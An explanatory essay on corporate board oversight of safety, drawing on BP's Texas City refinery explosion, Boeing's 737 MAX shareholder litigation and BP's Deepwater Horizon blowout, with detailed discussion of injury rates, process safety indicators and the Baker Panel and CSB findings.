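# Safety expertise on company boards: BP after Texas City, Boeing after the 737 MAX, and the lessons for AI companies

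## What a board does about safety, and what kind of safety is at issue

A company's shareholders elect a board of directors to direct the business on their behalf. Where the business can kill people, safety is part of that work. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. After both disasters, people outside the company asked what the directors had known about the danger and whether they should have known more. The same questions now arise for companies that build advanced AI, and one proposal is to put safety experts on their boards.

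### What a board keeps and what it hands over

The board of a company as large as Boeing directs the people who manage the business rather than managing it itself. Boeing is a Delaware corporation, as many big American companies are, and section 141 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* allows either arrangement.

BP is British, but its division of labor was much the same. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former US Secretary of State James Baker, reported that BP's board set the company's goals, approved its five-year and annual plans, made broad policy decisions and monitored the chief executive, then John Browne. The board delegated all executive management to him. Browne delegated in turn to the heads of three business segments, and so on down to the manager of each refinery, who had wide latitude in running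 the plant and answered for its profits and losses. BP's principle was that "authority is delegated, but accountability is not," meaning that whoever hands down a job still has to answer for it to the level above. The board limited what Browne could do, but its limits on safety were very general. He was not to ignore the health, safety and environmental consequences of an action.

A board keeps the big decisions about goals and money, and it checks on management. Executives who sit on the board cannot very well check on themselves, so much of the checking falls to the non-executive directors, the board members outside management (Americans call them outside or independent directors).

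Boards usually split this work among committees. Delaware law lets a board delegate most of its powers to a committee of one or more directors. BP's board had five committees of non-executive directors, and one of them, the Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee (EEAC), oversaw every non-financial risk, including safety. Boeing's board also had five standing committees in the years before the crashes. The shareholders' complaint, as summarized by the Delaware judge Zurn (2021) in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, alleged that none of their charters mentioned airplane safety. The audit committee handled risk in general but in practice looked mainly at financial risk.

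Non-executive directors work part-time and learn most of what they know about safety from management, even when the board has a safety committee. Boeing's current Aerospace Safety Committee, formed after the crashes, met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. It received extensive information, all of it from inside the company. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, listed a register of safety and quality risks, reports on recent incidents involving Boeing aircraft, updates on the system through which employees raise concerns, and special reports on matters such as the repair of production defects.

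The law accepts this dependence. Under the Delaware Code, a director who relies in good faith on reports from officers, employees, board committees or carefully chosen outside experts is "fully protected". A dozen people probably couldn't oversee a company with more than 150,000 employees any other way. But a report can still leave out something important, and a director may need to understand the technology to notice the omission. This is probably the best reason to have safety expertise on a board.

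### Safety expertise and general risk experience

From here on, safety expertise means professional knowledge of how the company's own technology can cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Many directors have more general risk experience. A retired finance chief who has chaired several audit committees will know how to test a control or question a forecast, but those skills, though useful, will not help much in judging whether a pressure-relief system is big enough.

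The membership of the Baker Panel shows the difference fairly well. Besides Baker himself, its eleven members included a former US senator, a former Arkansas secretary of state, and two safety specialists. Dennis Hendershot was a chemical engineer with more than 35 years in plant design and process safety, and Nancy Leveson of MIT had pioneered the study of safety in software-intensive systems. Hendershot would count as a safety expert on the board of any oil refiner. Leveson would be the more natural choice for an aircraft maker with a problem in its flight-control software. Baker would not count as a safety expert on either board, despite his experience of making important decisions.

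Admiral Frank Bowman, another member, is a harder case. He ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program for eight years and presumably knows as much as anyone about organizing people to work with a dangerous machine, in his case a reactor. It is unclear how much of that knowledge applies to a different technology, and the definition above does not settle the question.

After investigating the Texas City explosion, the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) asked BP to appoint a non-executive director with expertise and experience in both refinery operations and process safety. The CSB revisited this recommendation in March 2025 in *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*.

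### The Texas City explosion

Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases from industrial processes, while personal safety means preventing injuries to individual workers from causes such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents. A company can be good at personal safety and bad at process safety, as the events at Texas City illustrate. The account here follows the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's final report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

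The accident began in a unit that made high-octane components for gasoline. The unit included the raffinate splitter, a 170-foot steel tower that separated a hydrocarbon mixture into lighter and heavier liquids. On 23 March 2005, operators were restarting this section of the unit after a month of maintenance. The CSB cited one industry estimate that process safety incidents are five times as frequent during start-ups as during normal running.

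The night shift began filling the tower. The gauge measured the liquid level only within a five-foot span near the bottom. One high-level alarm went off at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on for the rest of the day, but a second, independent alarm that should have sounded never did. The operators stopped filling when the gauge read 99 percent. The liquid was at 13 feet, above the gauge's range. The night's lead operator went home about an hour early. The logbook gave the next shift a single line: "Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with."

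The day shift resumed at 9:51 a.m. Through a misunderstanding about which storage tanks were full, the operator at the control board closed the valve that let heavy liquid out of the tower. Liquid kept going in at 20,000 barrels a day, and for about three hours almost none came out. Meanwhile the crew lit the furnace that heated the tower's contents. The gauge showed a level that was high but slowly falling, which is what the board operator expected to see as a tower warmed up. The CSB later worked out the true level:

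| Time | Level on the gauge | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

Shortly before 1 p.m. the board operator, worried that nothing was leaving the tower, started the outflow. This made things worse for a while, because the hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed. The tower's contents heated rapidly, expanded and began to boil, and at about 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled over the top into a pipe meant for vapor.

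That pipe ran 148 feet down the outside of the tower to three relief valves, devices that open when pressure gets too high. The weight of the liquid in the pipe roughly tripled the pressure at the bottom, from about 21 to 64 pounds per square inch. The valves opened for six minutes and sent about 52,000 gallons of flammable liquid to a blowdown drum, a vessel for catching such discharges. The drum's stack was a 1950s design that opened to the air. Neither BP nor Amoco, the previous owner, had ever connected it to a flare to burn off the vapors safely. The drum was too small, so it and the stack filled, and liquid shot out of the top.

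The liquid evaporated as it fell, forming a cloud of flammable vapor. The cloud ignited at 1:20 p.m., probably from the engine of a diesel pickup truck idling about 25 feet from the drum. All 15 people who died were contractors in or near temporary trailers, some of which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum. None of the 15 was needed for the start-up. Another 180 people were injured, and BP lost more than $1.5 billion.

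### Why the injury rate gave no warning

Before the explosion, Texas City's recordable injury rate was a third of the industry average, even though several workers had died there in 2004. The rate is the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked, which is roughly what 100 employees work in a year. BP counted a death the same as any other recordable injury.

The Baker Panel gave reasons to doubt that such a figure measures safety in general. The hazards that cause personal injuries are close to the worker, who can usually do something about them, and the protections are few and simple: training, machine guards and protective equipment. Process safety depends on many controls, both physical, such as alarms and barriers, and organizational, such as procedures and supervision. The panel thought that both kinds of accident mostly result from weak management systems,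 but a company with a good system for preventing falls does not necessarily have a good one for preventing explosions.

Explosions are also much rarer than injuries, which happen often enough to give a meaningful rate. Suppose one refinery has a 1 in 50 chance of a major explosion each year and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The more dangerous refinery would go ten years without a major explosion about 82 percent of the time, and the safer one about 99 percent of the time. Ten years without an explosion is therefore weak evidence about which of the two a director is overseeing.

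Process safety specialists get around this by tracking two kinds of measure. Lagging indicators count harm or incidents that have already happened, such as injuries and unplanned leaks of hazardous material. Leading indicators track whether a plant is keeping up its safeguards, such as the share of equipment overdue for inspection. Leading indicators are not perfect predictors, since a valve can fail the week after it passes inspection. Both the Baker Panel and the CSB recommended using both kinds together.

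The injury rate was a lagging indicator, but its more serious flaw was that it measured personal safety, not process safety. Leaks, a lagging indicator of process safety, were much more alarming. They rose at Texas City from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, and in the CSB's view BP tracked them but did not manage them. A leading indicator was also getting worse. The refinery aimed to complete 90 percent of its process safety action items, the fixes its own reviews had called for, but its completion rate fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004. The manager in charge noted that the decline followed the removal of this measure from the bonus formula in 2003.

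In fairness to BP, other companies also relied on injury rates, and in 2007 the United States still had no generally accepted lagging indicator for process safety. The American Petroleum Institute published a standard set of leading and lagging indicators only in April 2010, in response to a CSB recommendation. In 2004 there were no standard industry figures on process safety for a BP director to request, so the director would have had to know enough to ask about leaks and overdue repairs. This supports having safety expertise on the board, though it assumes that management would have answered candidly.

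### Whose loss a shareholder lawsuit is about

Much of what is publicly known about Boeing's board comes from derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors or officers. Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders, as the State of Delaware explains in *The Delaware Way*. If they fail in those duties and the company loses money, the legal claim belongs to the company. But the board normally decides whether the company sues, and directors are unlikely to sue themselves. Delaware therefore lets shareholders take over the claim if they can show, with specific facts, that a majority of the board faces a substantial likelihood of liability and so cannot be trusted with the decision. Zurn called this "extremely difficult to do" in a 2021 ruling that Boeing's shareholders had done it. In the same opinion,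 she acknowledged that the primary victims of the 737 MAX crashes were the dead and their families, and that it might seem callous to speak of anyone else. The suit concerned a second set of victims, Boeing and its stockholders, who had lost billions of dollars, and its outcome neither compensates the families nor measures their loss.

### Knowledge, information and law

After a disaster, critics of a board often make three complaints at once: that no director had safety expertise, that the reports the directors received did not show the real state of the safeguards, and that the directors broke the law. These complaints are easier to assess separately.

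A board may have an expert director who never receives the figures that matter, or it may receive them and have nobody who can interpret them. Either board may still be within the law. Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company's central risks, but it does not require that effort to succeed. The sources also apply different standards. The Baker Panel judged BP's board against a standard of excellence and expressly did not assess legal compliance, so its criticisms do not show that anyone breached a legal duty. In 2021, Zurn was deciding only whether the shareholders' suit against Boeing's directors could go ahead, and took the facts largely from the shareholders' complaint. The ruling went against the directors but did not find that they had broken the law.

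## What BP's board was told, and what two inquiries found in 2007

Each year, BP's management sent the board's safety committee, the EEAC, a report on company-wide health, safety and environmental performance. The Baker Panel read the reports for 1999 to 2005. These reports are probably the best evidence of what the directors knew about process safety before the Texas City explosion, although the committee may have learned other things in meetings.

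### How the refineries dropped out of view

From 2003, each refinery manager wrote a yearly report for the vice-president in charge of refining. The refining business combined these into one report on its worldwide operations, which no longer gave separate information on each refinery, for the chief executive of BP's refining and marketing segment. The segment then combined the information on refining with that on its other businesses in a report to Browne, and BP produced a summary of the whole group's performance for the EEAC.

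According to the CSB, BP's written policy required each refinery manager to report to the group chief executive, but the managers eventually sent their reports only to the refining vice-president's staff.

Some merging was unavoidable in a company of BP's size, but it removed some very useful facts. In August 2004, Texas City's process safety manager told the plant's other managers that process safety incidents there had cost $136 million so far that year, over 90 percent of such losses at all BP's refineries. Over five years, the site's share was 45 percent. Even a director who had the total for all the refineries could not have told from it that nearly all of that year's losses came from one site.

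The choice of measures further limited what directors could learn. The committee's report for 2005 tracked deaths, injuries that kept people off work, recordable injuries, uncontrolled releases, greenhouse gas emissions, and fines and penalties. The Baker Panel described these as mainly injury and environmental measures. That is slightly harsh, because BP's 2006 definitions listed uncontrolled releases among its measures of plant integrity. Still, a company-wide count of releases did not show directors which plants had them.

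### Warnings in words, progress in numbers

Management repeatedly warned the committee about process safety. The table shows those warnings alongside the injury figures in the same reports, as the Baker Panel quoted or summarized them. "Days-away cases" are injuries serious enough to keep someone off work.

| Report for | Warnings about process safety and safety management | Injury figures |
|---|---|---|
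| 2000 | Three serious incidents at Grangemouth, Scotland; process safety one of three key risks | Deaths down 38%, rate of days-away cases down 17% |
| 2001 | Failure of process equipment "remains a high risk issue"; integrity problem causes a major outage at Texas City | Safety performance in the industry's top quarter |
| 2002 | Hydrogen fluoride releases at three refineries; group standards not fully adopted | Workforce deaths down 25%, third-party deaths up 28%, rate of days-away cases down 20% |
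| 2003 | Early 2004 incidents at Texas City and in Egypt reflect older process safety failings; uneven use of the group's process safety standard | "Overall" safety up 16%, based on injury frequency |
| 2004 | No material improvement in "widespread tolerance" of breaches of basic rules | "Overall" safety up 6%, on the same basis |
| 2005 | Poor tracking and completion of corrective actions | In line with past improvement, leaving out the Texas City explosion |

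A director who read only the warnings would have concluded that BP had trouble controlling dangerous equipment and that its remedies were not working very well. In the 2003 report, management told the committee that the greatest risks at process plants came from releases of toxic materials and highly flammable gases or liquids, and that its greatest concern was their effect on nearby communities and "occupied buildings". This was the general kind of accident that later happened at Texas City, where the people who died were in or near occupied trailers.

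But the warnings were general, while the injury figures were precise and improved almost every year. Many directors are used to trusting numbers over verbal descriptions, and such a director could easily have been reassured.

In 2000, BP's complex at Grangemouth had a power failure, a ruptured steam main and a fire within two weeks. Nobody was seriously hurt, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive attributed to luck. One lesson from the investigations was that managers had been falsely reassured by the rate of injuries that kept people off work. The Baker Panel concluded that BP had learned from Grangemouth that injury data were a poor guide to process risk, yet management kept presenting these data to the committee as a measure of overall safety.

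In the report for 2002, management said it would monitor and openly report two better measures: the percentage of planned inspections that were overdue, and the number of times hazardous material escaped from equipment. But none of the later reports to the committee discussed how BP was doing on either.

The reports also arrived late. Management produced the 2002 report in mid-2003 and the 2005 report in July 2006. On that schedule, the committee would have received the 2004 report only after the explosion in March 2005, so the last annual report it saw beforehand would have been the one for 2003.

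This may help explain a disagreement between the two inquiries. Texas City had three major accidents in 2004: a fire in March that did $30 million of damage, a contractor's fatal fall in May, and a release of hot water and steam in September that killed two workers. The CSB wrote that the safety reports to BP's executives and board mentioned none of them. That overstates the omission, because the 2003 report did cite a fire at the Texas City refinery in early 2004. The committee therefore had at least one warning about the site, in a sentence that also mentioned an incident in Egypt.

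### Did safety improve in 2003?

In the same 2003 report, management told the committee that process safety had improved. It said its new risk plans had reduced major incidents related to plant integrity from 63 in 2002 to 37 in 2003. High-potential incidents, those that could have been much worse, had fallen from 477 to 402.

The Baker Panel thought this claim suggested "a lack of understanding". It argued that process accidents are too infrequent for a year-to-year change to be strong evidence about safety. That is true of a single refinery, but less true of these totals, which are fairly large.

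If incidents happened independently and the underlying risk was the same in both years, each of the 100 major incidents was as likely to happen in 2002 as in 2003. A split of 63 to 37, or a more uneven one, would then occur only about 1.2 percent of the time. The same calculation for the 879 high-potential incidents also gives a little over 1 percent. Luck is therefore not a very good explanation of either decrease.

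However, the incidents may not be independent, because one badly maintained unit can cause several in a few months. If incidents typically came in pairs, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time, so it would be much weaker evidence of a real difference.

The counts also depended on people reporting what went wrong, so a fall could mean that people had stopped reporting incidents. Texas City's 2005 safety plan listed unreported incidents as a key risk and attributed them to fear of the consequences. The CSB found eight earlier incidents involving the blowdown system that overflowed in 2005. BP and Amoco had investigated only two of them as safety incidents, and three appeared in no BP database.

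Even if the fall was real, a company-wide total could improve while some refineries got worse. Leaks at Texas City were already rising in 2003, the year for which management was claiming progress. They went from 399 to 493 that year, a change that chance would produce less than once in 500 tries on the coin-toss assumption. Leaks were also rising at the small refinery in Toledo, Ohio. They reached 99 in 2005, more than five times the number at any of the three refineries besides Toledo and Texas City.

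The Baker Panel also pointed to overdue inspections at the refinery in Whiting, Indiana, which it described as increasing from 2002 to 2004. Its figures show a fall from 619 in 2002 to 510 in 2003, then a sharp rise to 945 in 2004. They still support the case for separate figures for each refinery, since a director who followed Whiting would have had a reason to ask what had happened in 2004.

Separate figures would have needed careful reading, though. Inspectors check the thickness of a pipe at many points. Some refineries counted every overdue point, while others counted whole piping systems, which could each contain hundreds or thousands of points. Whiting counted both ways, and at the end of 2003 it had 442 overdue piping inspections by system, or 68,164 by point. The refinery at Cherry Point, Washington, reported almost none, but the panel doubted its data after consultants found problems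 with how the refinery set inspection intervals and tracked inspections.

Texas City's overdue inspections fell from 2,105 in 2002 to 1,641 in 2003, while its leaks were rising. A director who had both figures would have had to judge which mattered more, or find someone who could. More information would have helped BP's committee only if one of its members could tell that the figures 442 and 68,164 were for the same pipes.

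### A measure that does not wait for someone to get hurt

The Baker Panel wanted BP's board to receive leading and lagging indicators for process safety, and it sketched a lagging one to show what it meant. The process incident index counts fires, damaging explosions, hazardous releases, and the injuries and deaths that result from process incidents. A death counts as ten. The total is then scaled in the same way as an injury rate:

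index = (counts ÷ hours worked) × 200,000

In the panel's example, a plant has 400 employees who work 800,000 hours in a year. It has ten fires, one of which causes a serious injury and a death. Another involves the release of 2,000 pounds of flammable material. A separate release of hot condensate injures two people, and there are eight other releases big enough to fall under federal notification rules. The second column below shows the same year if the fires and releases had hurt nobody.

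| | Panel's example | Same events, nobody hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Fires | 10 | 10 |
| Large release of flammable material | 1 | 1 |
| Other notifiable releases | 8 | 8 |
| Injuries | 3 | 0 |
| One death, counted as ten | 10 | 0 |
| Total counts | 32 | 19 |
| Process incident index | 8.0 | 4.75 |
| Injury rate, as BP calculated it | 1.0 | 0 |

The last row assumes that the plant had no other injuries. In the second column, the plant had ten fires and nine sizable releases in a year, but its injury rate is zero. Managers who watched only that rate might well conclude that the plant was safe. The index also falls, because nobody was hurt, but at 4.75 it still shows a serious problem.

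The index is crude. A short circuit in a 120-volt switch counts as one fire, the same as a blaze that destroys a unit. If nobody were hurt, an explosion as big as the one at Texas City might add only three counts, one each for the fire, the explosion and the release.

The index would also have missed some of the clearest warnings at Texas City. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the tower rose above the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups. An overfilled tower adds nothing to the index unless something burns, breaks or escapes, and the opening of a relief valve does not count by itself. Catching this kind of problem takes leading indicators or somebody who looks at the start-up records.

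The Baker Panel knew that the index was rough and meant it to be temporary. It gave BP six months to start using a reasonable set of indicators because it thought a long search for perfect ones would probably do more harm than good. This seems right, since the committee would have learned more about process safety from even a crude count of fires than from another year of injury rates.

### What the Baker Panel found about the board

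The Baker Panel did not find that BP's directors lacked process safety expertise, and it was not in a good position to make such a finding. The panel had no direct contact with the board. It heard a presentation from BP's corporate secretary, read the annual reports and parts of some minutes of EEAC meetings, and asked executives about the board's oversight. It could therefore say a good deal about what management had told the directors, but little about what they had understood or asked.

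The panel formally found that the board "has not ensured, as a best practice," that management had put in place an integrated, comprehensive and effective system for managing process safety at the five US refineries. It added that it was not suggesting the directors had failed in any legal duty. It said management was mainly responsible for building the system, and the board was responsible for making sure management did so.

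The Baker Panel concluded that BP's executives either had not received information suggesting problems at particular refineries or had not responded to it effectively, but it did not determine which.

The panel acknowledged that the board had been monitoring process safety "as BP executive and corporate management have presented that performance". If management's own system was not working, how could the board have found out? For an answer the panel turned to Britain, where the authorities had been thinking about directors and safety for several years. It borrowed seven principles from a 2006 report that Jacqui Boardman and Angus Lyon had written for the Health and Safety Executive. In short, they are:

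1. All directors should clearly understand the main process safety issues in their business and keep developing their knowledge.
2. All directors should understand their legal responsibilities and their role, and at least one should have the extra job of overseeing and challenging how the company governs process safety.
3. The board should set the tone on safety and encourage open communication about it.
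4. The board should understand the risks, including market pressures that might compromise its values.
5. The board should set safety targets and link executives' incentives to them, using both leading and lagging indicators.
6. The board should make sure that controls are adequate and that people can challenge management's systems and results.
7. The board should build process safety into its own work and that of its committees.

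Boardman and Lyon wrote about occupational health and safety, and the Baker Panel replaced those words with "process safety". The change makes little difference to most of the list, but it matters more for the first principle, because a layperson can much more easily understand how people fall off ladders than how a distillation tower overfills.

The first principle is also the closest the panel came to a view on directors' expertise. It calls for some understanding from everyone rather than for one specialist. A board with no engineers could satisfy it through good training, and one excellent engineer would not make up for a dozen uninterested colleagues.

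Two of the panel's ten recommendations deal with expertise. In Recommendation 3, the panel asked BP to make sure that executives, refining managers, supervisors, workers and contractors had an appropriate level of process safety knowledge, but it did not name the board. In Recommendation 9, it asked the board to monitor both the refineries' process safety and BP's progress on the other recommendations. To do this well, the panel wrote, the board "may determine that it needs additional process safety resources and/or expertise". The panel said the board should work out what it needed in order to challenge what management reported.

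Recommendation 9 required only one form of outside help, an independent monitor. For at least five years, this person or team would have access to process safety experts and report annually to the board on BP's progress, and the board would publish the reports. The panel was thus fairly unconcerned about whether the directors had expertise themselves, provided they could get it from a source independent of management.

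### What the CSB found

The CSB's March 2007 report explicitly found that no BP director had "a background in refinery operations or process safety", although a board committee monitored safety. British guidance recommended making one director responsible for leadership on health and safety, but the board had not done so.

The CSB went further than the Baker Panel partly because it had a different job. Two days after the CSB's report came out, Frank Bowman, the retired admiral on the panel, told a congressional committee that the panel's charter directed it not to assign blame or duplicate the CSB's search for root causes (Bowman, 2007, *Written Statement of Retired Admiral Frank L. "Skip" Bowman*). The panel studied how BP managed process safety at all five refineries, while the CSB was trying to explain one explosion. The CSB's list of root causes began with the BP board's ineffective oversight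 of safety culture and accident prevention.

The CSB's finding on directors' backgrounds takes up half a sentence. In the surrounding passage, the CSB does not review the directors' careers or argue that a better-qualified board would have prevented the accident. The finding is also in the present tense, so strictly it describes the board of March 2007. The CSB presumably thought the same had been true in 2005 but did not say so.

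The CSB recommended that BP add a non-executive director with expertise in both fields and put that person on the EEAC (R11). It evidently did not think this would be enough, because it made two more recommendations to the board. The board was to make sure that executives set up a system in which employees could report incidents without fear of retaliation, and in which someone acted on the reports (R12). It was also to make sure that executives used leading and lagging indicators of process safety (R13).

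In the same passage, the CSB criticized BP for cutting budgets despite serious safety problems at Texas City. The cuts began before BP owned the refinery, and capital spending there fell by 84 percent between 1992 and 2000, mostly under Amoco. In 1999, after BP and Amoco merged, Browne told BP's business units to cut their cash costs by at least 25 percent from 1998 levels by 2001. One refinery manager thought this was unsafe and refused to make the full cut. Texas City came close to the target within a year, and its capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance fell by 45 percent. BP's own analysis in 2002 concluded that the refinery's equipment problems were "clearly linked" to a decade of lower maintenance spending.

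In late 2004, the leaders of BP's refining business asked Texas City for another 25 percent cut in 2005, this time to capital spending. The refinery's manager objected that the cut was too deep and got less than half of the money restored. The CSB described this negotiation elsewhere in its report, but in its passage on the board it mentioned only the 25 percent cut. Texas City made more than $1 billion in profit in 2004, the most of any BP refinery.

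The CSB wrote that people at "the highest levels" of BP had made these decisions. It identified executives, namely Browne in 1999 and the refining leadership in 2004. It did not describe the directors debating either cut or hearing the refinery manager's objections. The board approved BP's annual plans, so it presumably approved the totals, but a single refinery is also hard to see in a total for capital spending.

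The CSB concluded that budget cuts had impaired process safety at Texas City. The Baker Panel said that it did not have enough information to decide whether BP had ever intentionally withheld resources from safety to save money, a point that Bowman repeated to Congress. These findings are compatible, because executives can underfund a refinery's maintenance without meaning to make it dangerous, especially if they think its injury rate shows that it is safe.

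### Missing information or missing competence?

The case that BP's directors lacked information is the better documented of the two. The reports they received contained no separate results for individual refineries, and management never delivered the two indicators it had promised. The most alarming evidence came in January 2005, when a consulting firm called Telos reported an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" among people at Texas City. The refinery's managers presented the main findings to two of BP's refining vice-presidents in February, but the CSB did not trace the findings any higher.

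However, management had told the committee year after year that process safety was a serious risk and that parts of BP were not following the rules. A capable director with no engineering background could have asked which sites were the worst, or what had happened to the two missing indicators. We do not know whether anyone did, because the Baker Panel saw only parts of some meeting minutes. If nobody asked, the directors may have lacked persistence as much as expertise.

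The best evidence that BP's board lacked competence, and not just information, comes from the company's executives. The senior safety official for refining told investigators that the leadership had considered intervening further at Texas City but had not done so because the injury rate was improving. The executives knew much more than the directors did, including about the three deaths in 2004, the decaying equipment and the overdue repairs. They still gave great weight to the injury rate, which does not measure the risk of a major accident. Giving the board the same information would not have achieved much if the directors had made the same mistake.

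The executives who misread the injury rate were running a refining business, and their knowledge of refineries did not protect them from the error. Appointing a director from the industry might therefore not have solved the problem, which is a good reason for the CSB to have asked for expertise in process safety as well. The error also suggests that Recommendation 3, which focused on executives and managers, was at least as important as R11. BP had no senior leader for process safety dedicated to its refining business, so an expert director would have had no obvious counterpart to question.

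If BP had appointed such a director in mid-2003, when management promised the new indicators, the director would probably have insisted on seeing them for each refinery and learned that leaks at Texas City were rising fast. The director might then have asked for BP's own 2002 study of the site, which had warned of "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident". The explosion was still nearly two years away. But the director would then have had to persuade colleagues and executives to spend a lot of money on an old refinery while the company was trying to cut costs, and expertise helps much less with that than with finding the danger.

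The two diagnoses are hard to separate because the figures and an expert director would each have been of limited use without the other. The evidence shows that the board received poor information. The lack of an expert director was also a gap, but nobody has established that it contributed to the accident.

### BP's response at the time

The CSB called for an independent review on 17 August 2005, before it had finished its own investigation, and BP agreed the same day. BP paid for the Baker Panel and Browne appointed its members, but the panel alone controlled what it published.

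BP was slower to stop relying on injury rates. In June 2005, three months after the explosion, it prepared a paper of "key messages" on safety that reviewed deaths and injuries but contained no historical measures of process safety. In July 2006, management was still telling the EEAC that safety performance had continued to improve if Texas City was excluded. By the end of its review, however, the Baker Panel saw a shift in BP's understanding of process safety, and thought the money and staff BP had promised were a major commitment, if taken at face value.

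BP's answer to R11 was more guarded. According to the CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, BP agreed with the "spirit" of the recommendation, that the board should be responsible for monitoring process safety at the refineries and able to do it. This was a looser commitment than appointing a director with two specified kinds of professional experience, because it let BP decide how much of that ability its directors needed to have themselves and how much it could hire. The CSB did not close the recommendation until May 2016.

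## What BP changed, and what Deepwater Horizon showed, 2007 to 2016

BP strengthened its board safety committee, hired an outside refinery expert, gave the directors new safety figures and gradually added directors with relevant experience, but it did not make the single appointment that R11 called for. On 20 April 2010, when only some of these changes were in place, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, and the explosion and fire killed 11 people.

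### BP's alternatives to an expert director

In 2006, before either inquiry had reported, BP reconstituted the EEAC as the Safety, Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee (SEEAC). According to the CSB's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), part of its investigation of the 2010 disaster, BP also widened the committee's role and authority over health and safety risks. The company set up a Group Operational Risk Committee at its top level and began producing the Orange Book, a quarterly set of safety figures for senior executives and the board.

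L. Duane Wilson was the closest match to the director the CSB wanted. BP appointed him from 1 May 2007 as the independent monitor that the Baker Panel had called for in Recommendation 9 (BP, 2007). Wilson was a chemical engineer who had joined the oil company Conoco in 1962, managed its process engineering for seven years and retired in 2002 as a vice-president of ConocoPhillips. He had also sat on the Baker Panel. He seems to have had the professional background that R11 specified, so BP could presumably have offered him a seat on the board.

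Instead, Wilson reported to the SEEAC's chairman, and the committee was to publish a report based on his assessments. He had no vote when the board approved a budget. An adviser can spend weeks inside refineries, which is an advantage over a part-time director. But BP hired Wilson only to monitor progress on the panel's recommendations at its five US refineries. He knew those recommendations well because he had helped write them, but for the same reason he may not have been the best person to notice what they left out, such as drilling.

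The new directors came later. Paul Anderson joined the board on 1 February 2010 (BP, 2010), eleven weeks before the blowout. He had been chief executive of three energy companies, BHP Billiton, Duke Energy and PanEnergy, according to Convenience Store News' *BP Board Appoints Non-Executive Director*. This excellent general experience probably taught him a good deal about safety, but a person can run an energy company without knowing how a well or a refinery fails.

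The CSB evidently did not count it. The agency found that on the day of the blowout, BP still had no independent director with a background in refinery operations and process safety, and no independent member of the SEEAC had a professional background in offshore drilling.

Frank Bowman, the retired admiral from the Baker Panel, did not join the board until 8 November 2010, more than six months after Deepwater Horizon, the second of BP's two worst accidents. He was the board's first director with a career in preventing technological accidents, though his field was nuclear reactors. In the announcement by BP (2010), the chairman, Carl-Henric Svanberg, cited Bowman's long safety experience and knowledge of BP.

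### The Macondo blowout

The Deepwater Horizon was a drilling rig owned by Transocean, a contractor. In April 2010 its crew was finishing BP's Macondo well and preparing to leave it sealed until BP was ready to produce oil. The weight of the drilling mud in the well had so far helped to hold back the oil and gas below.

Oil and gas began to flow when the crew replaced this mud with seawater, which is much lighter, according to the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012). The crew went ahead even though tests had not shown that the well was properly sealed.

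The Deepwater Horizon accident killed 11 people, injured 17 others, and caused a huge oil spill. BP's shares lost more than 48 percent of their value in just over two months, and BP later agreed to an $18.7 billion settlement with the US government.

### What the directors could see of drilling

BP's new oversight formally covered drilling. The SEEAC's job extended to the whole company, and the Orange Book included figures for BP's upstream business, which finds and produces oil and gas. But those figures were for the whole world, so a single well in the Gulf of Mexico was even harder to see in them than Texas City had been in the refining totals.

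The CSB also criticized the Orange Book for including no information on the condition of the safeguards that prevent a major accident, and for setting no targets. Without targets, a director could see that a number had fallen but not whether it was as low as BP had intended.

More detailed figures would not have helped much, to judge by those that BP's own managers used. The leaders of its Gulf of Mexico business had a separate report, the Maroon Book, which drew on many of the same measures. Some of its entries for 2009 were:

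| Measure | Gulf of Mexico, 2009 |
|---|---|
| Recordable injury rate | 0.9 for BP, 0.54 for contractors |
| High-potential incidents | 11, only one of them related to process safety |
| Unplanned releases from equipment | 26 for BP, 2 for contractors |
| Overdue inspections and tests | No number |
| Assessments of major accident risk completed | No number |
| Actions completed after those assessments | No number |

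The CSB wrote that the leading indicators had no data. This is slightly unfair, since BP also classified its nine reports on lessons from serious incidents as a leading indicator. But the number of reports is better evidence of paperwork than of the condition of any well. The three blank rows at the bottom of the table were the ones that might have shown whether BP was maintaining its safeguards.

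The Maroon Book also had no figure for well kicks. A kick is an unwanted flow of fluid into a well, which can turn into a blowout if the crew does not control it. A drilling specialist would probably consider kicks one of the most obvious things to count. Several of the Transocean rigs working for BP had experienced kicks, and Transocean compiled annual statistics on them. As with the leaks at Texas City, the data existed but did not appear in the reports that went to top leadership.

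BP published some safety figures for the whole company. Those below come from BP's five-year summary, with employees' and contractors' deaths added together.

| | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordable injury rate | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Deaths | 7 | 7 | 5 | 18 | 14 |
| Losses of primary containment | – | – | 658 | 537 | 418 |
| Oil spills of a barrel or more | 417 | 340 | 335 | 234 | 261 |

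In 2009 BP had its lowest injury rate of the five years and its highest number of deaths. In his letter in that year's annual report, the chief executive, Tony Hayward, cited the injury rate as evidence of progress on safety.

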